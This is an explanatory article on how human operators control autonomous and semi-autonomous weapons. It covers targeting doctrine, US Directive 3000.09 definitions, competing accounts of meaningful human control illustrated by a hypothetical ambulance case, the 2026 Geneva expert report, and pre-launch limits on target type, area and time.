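# How human operators control autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

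## The weapons, the people and the steps of an attack

In autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, a machine does parts of an attack that people once did, such as searching for targets, tracking them, choosing among them or timing the shot. Warships have carried some of these weapons for decades, and drones with a few automatic functions now fly every day in the war in Ukraine. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, wrote in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* in July 2026 that most states, international organisations and commentators want people to keep supervising such weapons. What that supervision involves depends on which parts of an attack the machine performs.

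An operator activates a weapon, supervises it or can stop it. A commander has the authority to order or approve an attack, but might never handle the weapon.

### How an attack proceeds

Armed forces set out the order of an attack in manuals on targeting, the work of choosing what to strike and with what. For strikes planned well ahead, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a six-phase cycle. It starts with the commander's objectives, followed by target development, an analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission itself and an assessment of the results. For targets that turn up at short notice, doctrine issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) has a quicker sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target and engage. In both, the basic steps are to find, identify, select, approve and engage a target, then assess the results.

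Intelligence analysts find possible targets in satellite images and intercepted signals, drone crews find them on video, and radar operators find them on a screen. NATO doctrine defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group on which a force could produce a physical or psychological effect. The United States entered a reservation because its own definition covers only entities or objects that perform a function for the enemy.

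The crew or the analysts then identify the object, establishing what it is and whose it is. Soldiers call a firm answer "positive identification". In a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification in dynamic targeting at the "fix" step, when the crew determines the target's position, before the decision to strike.

Selecting a target means choosing what to attack from everything the force has found and identified. In planned strikes, military planners and intelligence analysts select the targets and check each other's choices. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on the procedure, which warns that careless target development could have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. In a fast attack, a drone crew or a single officer watching a video feed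 may make the choice alone.

The commander approves or refuses the attack. How senior that commander must be depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. A legal adviser, whom US forces call a judge advocate, tells the commander whether the attack would be lawful but does not make the decision. The US Air Force covers this role in a legal appendix to its targeting doctrine. When there is no time to ask an adviser, the crew relies on rules that lawyers helped to write beforehand.

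An operator or a crew then engages the target by launching the weapon and, if necessary, guiding it. They can sometimes still call it off. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, three to six people are involved each time a first-person-view drone (a small drone that its pilot flies through an onboard camera) hits a target in Ukraine. Each drone has its own pilot. An operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive payload, and a commander decides whether to engage.

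Last, the crew and the analysts assess whether the strike hit, what it destroyed, whether it harmed civilians and whether to strike again. Discovering an error at this point can improve only the next attack.

When time is short, the steps stay in the same order, but the same person does several of them. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have to complete the whole sequence in less than a minute, and this kind of defence was the first in which navies had a computer carry out several of the steps.

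### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Most writers on the subject use the definitions in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision had only dropped the word "human" before "operator".

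A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The department allows the weapon to acquire and track possible targets, identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target at the end. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as a person decides which targets to engage, however much of the other work the machine does.

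A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific" group, but a model of tank does not. If a scout reports five tanks on a road and an operator sends a missile at those five, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a missile to search a valley for any tank of that model, the weapon is autonomous, even if the two missiles are identical. The classification can depend on tactics as much as on hardware. The department counts "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, as semi-autonomous when crews rely on procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of search when it switches on.

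Autonomy therefore describes individual functions rather than whole machines. Flying, navigating, searching, identifying, selecting and firing are separate functions, and a machine can perform any of them while a person does the rest. Under the US definition, a drone that takes off, crosses a front line and lands by itself is still semi-autonomous if an operator picks its target, while a gun bolted to a ship's deck is autonomous if it picks its own. Operators can also switch some weapons between the two categories, which is why the department writes of autonomous and semi-autonomous "modes of operation". Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has both.

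The department classes operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons. They select and engage targets by themselves, but their design lets the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The definitions are now in dispute. CSIS calls the US test "functional, not physical" and argues that software that assigns targets and directs drones should therefore count as a weapon in its own right. The directive currently excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it. CSIS's argument is strongest for software that also selects targets and orders the strike, because that software would be making the decision to attack and the policy does not clearly cover it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update but concedes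 that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The wording also affects money and contracts. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available.

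### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often use a different vocabulary, which comes from control engineering. The "loop" is the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after someone has approved the target. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. The three phrases roughly match semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and unsupervised autonomous weapons.

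Some people mistake phrases like "human in the loop" for rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out in 2022 that the phrase never appears in Defense Department policy, and that the department's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop. The 2023 version sets a looser standard, that designers allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require this, and the claim holds only if the loop includes whoever switched the weapon on, a definition under which almost no weapon has people out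 of the loop.

The phrases also describe a person's place in the process but not what that person knows or can do. An operator with four seconds to accept a machine's proposal, and no other source of information, is in the loop just as much as an analyst who has watched a building for a week. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) makes a similar complaint about a rival phrase, "meaningful human control", arguing that a force could satisfy it with "a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

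A weapon's place on the scale can also change. An operator who supervises a drone by radio is on the loop until the enemy jams the signal. The drone may then crash, turn back or continue the attack, depending on how its makers programmed it. If it continues, the operator is out of the loop without having chosen to be.

The vocabulary is still useful for distinguishing between approving an attack and vetoing it. The difference may soon matter more in US practice. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April. Under it, commanders would supervise attacks that AI initiates and could veto them, instead of approving each one in advance. The Pentagon has not released the text, so its exact terms are unknown. Diplomats have been moving to other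 terms. JURIST reports that the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons wrote in April 2026 of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Four kinds of system

All four of the following are in use in 2026, though the degree of autonomy varies a great deal from one to the next.

Air defence batteries combine radars, computers and launchers or guns to shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones. They are the oldest case of machines selecting targets. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, said American forces had used autonomy "for decades" and cited the Aegis system on destroyers and the Phalanx gun on ships and on land (DefenseScoop, 2023). The Department of Defense requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against sudden or massed attack and that fire at objects,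 not people. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose a newer system, Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. JURIST lists Bullfrog among fielded autonomous weapons, but to meet the US definition it would have to pick the target and fire, not just aim automatically.

Loitering munitions are flying bombs that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. In some models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. In others, the munition attacks whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensor signatures that it treats as a target. People often use the term for Russia's Shahed-type drones too, although most of these simply fly to coordinates that a crew entered before launch. Russia fired about 5,300 of them at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to a CSIS analysis.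 It is hard to establish how autonomous the weapons at the front are. The same analysis describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous and says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but it also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job from end to end. It reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine.

Remotely piloted drones range from large aircraft that crews fly from another continent to cheap first-person-view models. A person steers, watches and chooses the target, so in the US scheme these drones are semi-autonomous at most. They depend on a continuous radio link, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut, and this gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to automate. Drones of all types now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, according to CSIS. The Pentagon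 is gathering its scattered drone programmes under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Software that proposes targets is a decision support system and does not fire weapons itself. It combines satellite images, drone video and other data to mark possible targets, and may also rank them or match them with weapons. A person then decides. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Such software can propose targets for any of the other three kinds, or for a strike by an ordinary piloted aircraft.

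### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, places three duties on an attacker, whatever the weapon. The fullest written statement of these duties is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the duties as binding customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. They must also spare soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Fighters vary more than tanks in how they appear to a sensor. In a 2023 submission to the UN expert group, quoted by JURIST, the State of Palestine warned that a system might treat all men of military age as combatants.

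Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected concrete military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the morning of an offensive and very little a week later, so someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage for each attack, at the time.

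Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and warn them where circumstances permit. Verification can fail when the information is out of date. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly because outdated records listed it as a military facility.

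These duties bind people. The Protocol addresses several of the precautions to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and the Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war. Even after launch, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator who can neither watch the weapon nor recall it cannot do this, and has to rely on checks made before launch.

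## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to be their own decision. An operator who launches a weapon and can no longer watch or recall it has made a decision, but it is harder to say whether that operator still controls the attack. Most of the debate on this question uses the term "meaningful human control". According to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the British campaign group Article 36 first used the phrase in a 2013 paper on UK policy. By May 2014 it had become a major theme among diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

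Campaigners, security analysts, roboticists and philosophers have since tried to work out how much human control is enough. Four of their answers differ so much that the same attack can have enough control under one and too little under another.

### Four accounts

Article 36 set out its position most fully in a briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The briefing starts from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise that control.

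Roff and Moyes list what makes control stronger. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough that its users can find out why it acted a certain way. The user needs accurate information about the purpose of the attack, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. Someone has to start the attack while that information is still current, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Identifiable people must answer for the result.

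Roff and Moyes apply these requirements to each individual attack. The First Additional Protocol requires the people responsible for an attack to take precautions, and Roff and Moyes infer from this that a person must exercise judgement over each attack at the tactical level. In their view, a general's approval of a week-long campaign would not be enough, and a weapon may not start another attack without a person's order.

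The law does not define where one attack ends. An attack can include several shots at several objects, but Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how close together the objects must be or how long the shooting may last. An army could send an autonomous weapon after every truck of a certain type in a province and call the whole operation one attack. Roff and Moyes want a control requirement partly to prevent this, because a commander who authorises strikes over a wide area for a long time can know very little about any one of them.

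Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, began with the weapons that armed forces already use and looked for what their users have in common. They found three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
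3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre's standard is deliberately modest. They regard a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as being in control, even though the pilot knows only what sensors and computers show and a computer then guides the missile. No single person needs all the information, since a pilot can rely on planners and lawyers who answer for their own decisions. Even a missile that nobody can recall after launch may meet the standard, as long as its operators understand how it behaves and where it fails.

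Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, sets a much higher standard. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) draws on research into hurried and deliberate reasoning, and on a scale of five levels of control, to arrive at five necessary conditions. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
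2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow;
5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to an earlier version of these conditions, which the committee published in 2014. They argued that almost no past weapon meets the conditions, so a definition based on them can't explain what is new about autonomy. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, they wrote, and have never been able to call back a rock after throwing it.

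The objection is a good one against demanding "full" awareness, but it is less convincing against requiring the power to abort. A thrown rock lands within seconds, close to where someone aimed it, while a loitering munition may pick its target half an hour after launch. The power to abort matters more when the delay is longer and the machine makes more of the choice.

Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, discusses an ordinary air strike. On a night of cloud and heavy rain, a pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound that planners have chosen and checked. The pilot never sees the target. If one person has to meet all of Sharkey's conditions, nobody controls this strike, whereas Horowitz and Scharre would say that several people do. Umbrello agrees that the pilot's own control is not meaningful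 enough, and looks for control in the military organisation as a whole.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, base their account of control on a theory from the debate about free will. Under this theory, developed by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia makes it impossible to go outside and help a stranger does not meet the first requirement, because even a strong reason to go has no effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and turn the theory into two conditions for the weapon's design.

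They call the first condition tracking. The system has to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". To make this precise they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which turns on what would happen if the facts were different. Let *P* be the statement "this vehicle is an ambulance", and let *M* be the method by which a weapon classifies vehicles. *M* tracks *P* if both of these are true:

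- If *P* were false, *M* would not classify the vehicle as an ambulance.
- If *P* were true, *M* would classify the vehicle as an ambulance.

Both conditions have to hold in a wide variety of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly. It had learned to track the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures rather than the animals themselves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

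Tracking requires a weapon to classify what it detects correctly and to change its behaviour with the reasons of the people behind it. If they have reason to spare ambulances, the weapon must spare ambulances. Because no sensor is perfect, someone will have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

The second condition, tracing, deals with responsibility. It must be possible to trace what a weapon does back to at least one person who designed or used it, and who understood both what it could do and the moral significance of using it. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we still blame the driver for the earlier choice to drink. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to diagnostic software, quotes the requirement that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral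 understanding" on someone's part.

The reasons that the system tracks can belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator, so a weapon that nobody is watching could still be under meaningful human control. The authors point out that a weapon used for a bad cause could be too, because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

### An ambulance on a military road

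A hypothetical case shows the differences. An army expects an enemy supply column on a ten-kilometre stretch of road. A commander orders an attack on the column, and an operator launches a loitering munition with a target profile for heavy military trucks and a time limit of forty minutes. Every report that day has shown only supply traffic on the road. The crew has trained with the munition and knows that its infrared seeker cannot detect painted markings. After twenty-five minutes, a military ambulance carrying wounded soldiers comes down the road. It has the same chassis as the trucks, but the law protects it unless the enemy uses it for fighting.

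The verdict depends on what happens next, so the table covers three versions. In the first two, jamming has cut the radio link. In the third, the link works and the operator sees the ambulance on video with a minute left to call off the dive.

| Account | Link cut; seeker cannot tell the ambulance from a truck | Link cut; munition reliably recognises ambulances and flies on | Link works; operator has a minute to abort |
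|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably not under control | Probably under control | Under control |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Under control | Under control | Under control |
| Sharkey | Not under control | Not under control | Under control, if a minute is long enough to deliberate |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not under control | Under control | Under control, if the operator can take in the video and act on it |

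In the first version, the munition destroys the ambulance. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the commander was still in control, because the decision was conscious, the information was good, and the crew knew the weapon's limits. The deaths are then a terrible mistake that the commander has to answer for. Small changes to the facts would reverse this conclusion. If the staff had known about a field hospital at the end of the road, the information would no longer have been enough to judge the attack lawful. If nobody had tested the seeker on ambulances, the third component would be missing.

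Roff and Moyes would object less to the order than to the lack of any means to intervene after the link failed. A tactical commander ordered one attack, in a small area, for a short time. They accept intervention by "another system, process, or human", so a munition that broke off by itself when it lost the link or encountered an ambulance would come much closer to satisfying them. The table's answer is "probably" because they leave it to governments to decide how much of each element is enough. They would object more firmly to a munition that found no column and flew on to search the next valley, since nobody would have ordered that second attack.

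The first version meets only one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. It meets the tracing condition because the commander understood the weapon and the moral stakes, so there is someone to hold responsible. But the weapon was not under meaningful human control, because the munition would have behaved the same way whether the vehicle was carrying shells or wounded men, which fails the tracking condition.

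The second version meets the tracking condition but not Sharkey's conditions. Nobody is hurt, and the munition does what the commander would have wanted, but no person could notice the ambulance or react to it. One could reasonably object that the wounded soldiers were spared anyway. Sharkey's conditions, however, also protect against whatever the testers failed to foresee, such as a driver who waves a white flag or a farmer who has bought an old army truck. Tracking, properly applied, covers these cases too, since the facts involved are morally relevant. On a busy road there are soon too many such facts for any seeker to handle, so under both accounts a person has to watch. The accounts differ in practice mainly in places with few surprises, such as the open sea.

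### Control, judgement, oversight and presence

All four accounts hold that a person's mere presence is not enough for meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone in a room who has to press a button every time a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon each time with no idea at what or why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even real influence over the outcome may not be enough if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or has no way of knowing what the machine can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities, where involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective.

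An overseer monitors the weapon, can raise an alarm and may be able to intervene. This oversight amounts to control only if intervening can still change the result.

Judgement means deciding whether the vehicle is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A person can judge well without having control. For example, if an operator loses the link to the weapon and a scout then radios that an ambulance has turned onto the road, the operator knows what should happen but cannot make it happen. Conversely, a guard with a working stop switch and no screen can end the attack at any moment but has no basis for deciding when.

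In the final week of talks in Geneva, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, government experts argued at length about how to combine the words "human", "control" and "judgement". The chair's draft had changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that people had to control a weapon continuously while it operated. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, and that what matters is that people make the legal judgements and control measures put them into effect. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

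The order of the words matters in practice because, if only the judgement has to be human, a software limit that an engineer wrote years earlier can count as the control. This is reasonable for a limit on the search area, which works without anyone watching. But software is a poor substitute for a person in judging whether a particular truck is carrying wounded soldiers.

Singapore raised a practical objection to a proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate doubted that anyone could intervene usefully in the few seconds an air defence weapon may have to meet an incoming missile. The Red Cross's reading of international humanitarian law addresses this problem. Its delegate said the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects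 in the circumstances of a specific attack. A ship's crew can do that by switching its guns to automatic only when there are no airliners nearby.

### The American standard

The United States prefers the word "judgment", and its directive sets no minimum for the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that designs must allow. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the mission and even between functions of a single weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base under heavy attack might need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

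The provisions that support this standard are more concrete. Horowitz and Scharre's summary of the 2012 version includes realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, displays that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operation and protection against tampering. These overlap heavily with their own third component. Mako and Al-Thani go further, saying that in practice commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. That is a generous reading of "appropriate levels", since the phrase alone doesn't guarantee any of these abilities.

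At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Mako and Al-Thani report that the US has repeatedly argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them, and that people, from the designers to the commander, remain responsible in any case.

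The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks. In the first version of the ambulance case, the commander can easily be named as responsible, but that would not have saved anyone in the ambulance. The argument for flexibility is stronger, since a ship's gun and a loitering munition over a town need different control arrangements. But the Defense Department decides what is appropriate, and the phrase gives outsiders no way to show that the department has set the level too low. All three versions of the ambulance case could therefore meet the department's standard.

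### The Geneva report of September 2026

The experts who met in Geneva belong to a group set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a text. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, it adopted a nonbinding report containing "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons.

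Paragraph 25 describes the weapons as any grouping of weapons and other technology that can together identify, select and lethally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the adoption, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understandings, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" mean that the designers' purpose does not matter. The paragraph excludes some weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The chair explained this phrase much as the US directive does, as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class falls within the description.

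Agreement on the wording has not settled what it covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a "functionally integrated combination" of parts. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari argues that this covered only components that a weapon needs in order to work. It would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser and might include any networked sensor or program that could help to find a target. States might then have to include all of these in their legal reviews of new weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this. The chair told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing.

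The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a session a few days later in which the chair summarised for diplomats what the adopted report says about the human role. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. It specifies how people exercise both and lists relevant measures. It also sets out steps to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability.

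Under the drafts from the final week, users would be able to limit the types of target and the area and duration of the operation. Only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and there would be a way to deactivate it. Several delegations and the Red Cross also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which an earlier draft had contained. The final wording may differ from these drafts, because Austria complained after the adoption that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The measure on mission parameters was still in the text a few hours before the adoption, when Turkey put its interpretation of it on record.

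Turkey also stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. During the debate, Canada had said that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to apply together. The Red Cross disagreed, calling them a minimum that applied in full to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. The states reached consensus even though several of them disagreed about whether the central paragraphs imposed any obligations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress of the talks but gave states enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

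Opposition from states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, JURIST reported. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty with firmer limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of the Geneva report a strong enough basis for negotiations but proposed two additions.

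The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians at serious risk, along with soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that, once such weapons exist, police forces might use them, armed groups might acquire them, and people might use them for crime or terrorism.

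The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only while someone is using them for military purposes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and is an ordinary bus again before the strike. A tank's status does not change in this way, so a decision to attack one that was correct at launch is likely to be correct at impact.

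That reasoning addresses the delay between a person's decision and a machine's choice, the weakest point in Horowitz and Scharre's account. But it does not solve the ambulance case, because the commander had already limited the munition to military trucks and the ambulance matched that profile. Limiting target types reduces the number of protected people and objects a weapon will encounter, but the weapon must still distinguish them from its targets, or someone must keep it away from places where they are likely to appear.

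The ICRC also asked states to keep a rule from the draft that would forbid using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Under this rule, the commander would have to show good grounds for believing that no ambulance would use the road. A day of traffic reports might be enough for a forty-minute period in the afternoon, but hardly for a week.

### Is the phrase too vague?

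Critics have complained for years that "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition it could become "an empty platitude" that seems to settle the problems of autonomy but only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. They also noted that writers disagree about its legal status. Some see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law, while others see it as an additional rule that could make a weapon illegal even if its users obeyed every other law of war.

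Masoud Zamani argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that Article 36's original paper used the phrase both for something people should do in each attack and for the line between permissible and forbidden weapons. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General drew a more precise list of what people should retain from states' submissions, including sufficient information, judgement, limits on targets, duration and area, and the ability to change a weapon's objectives or switch it off. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features and ignores differences between weapons, since some munitions cannot return once activated. Zamani concludes that the idea works better as a framework for reviewing and designing weapons than as a battlefield test.

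Roff and Moyes reply that the vagueness is deliberate. In their view, "meaningful" indicates that governments still have to decide what form of control is necessary, and diplomats who fixate on the word have misunderstood its purpose. The open phrase gave states that disagreed about almost everything else a shared starting point. They add that requiring weapons to comply with the law, supposedly a firmer standard, is also vague. If armies can count a month of operations across a whole province as one "attack", a promise to judge the lawfulness of each attack does little to limit them.

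The law of war also relies on other open standards, such as proportionality, which commanders apply every day even though it has no set ratio. The comparison gives Roff and Moyes only limited support, because decades of military manuals, legal training and some court judgments have given proportionality a meaning that commanders can learn. Very little of this exists so far for meaningful human control.

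The vagueness of the phrase has helped get states to talk, but it has also let them agree without committing themselves. Both Russia and Austria can support the phrase, so it does not constrain Russia very much. After the September report, Russia told the other states that human control is important for complying with the law, but said in the same statement that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

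The phrase still has some content, because the four accounts agree that the person with the light bulb lacks meaningful control. A standard that excludes such arrangements already rules out some ways of using weapons that an army under time pressure might be tempted to use. The accounts disagree about how much a person must know at launch, whether someone must be able to stop the attack later, and whether a reliable machine can take that person's place. Negotiators could settle each of these questions for a given type of weapon without agreeing on a general definition. Even with a general definition, a crew preparing to launch a loitering munition would need more exact limits on what it may attack, how large an area it may search and when it has to stop.

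## Control set before launch: target type, area and time

Before launching a weapon that nobody will steer, its users can decide what it may attack, where and for how long it may search, how many times it may strike and what should make it shut down. They program some of these limits, and the hardware sets others. Wood (2026) points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and that one with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away.

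Hardware limits like these hold in almost all circumstances. The programmed limits work only if the user knows certain things about the weapon and the place where it will be used. Otherwise, the weapon can stay within every limit and still destroy a civilian object, such as a farmer's tractor.

### What the user must know

To rely on a target profile, the user has to know what else in the area produces the same sensor signatures. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so using it near an active building site would probably be unacceptable. On farmland, it might be acceptable at night, when the farmers have gone home but the enemy's tanks are still there.

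Users can tighten a target profile by requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence level required for an attack, or loading a list of markings that rule an attack out. Each method requires further knowledge of the conditions and the weapon's sensors. A tank on soft ground causes little vibration, so a weapon that requires a vibration reading will not attack real tanks there. The crew may then switch that sensor off and lose one check. A list of protected markings does not help in thick fog or when the seeker cannot detect paint.

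To set a search area, the user needs recent information about who and what is inside it, and needs to know how accurately the weapon can measure its position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone may cross the boundary while its computer still shows it inside, so a careful user leaves a margin between the boundary and the nearest village.

A time limit reduces the risk that the information used to plan an attack will be out of date when the weapon strikes. The safe limit depends on how quickly conditions in the area change. An hour may be short for open sea but far too long for a road junction.

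A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage when the other limits fail, but it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. Users also need to know whether the limit applies to each weapon or to the whole group. Drones that cannot communicate can't enforce a group limit, because they can't count each other's attacks.

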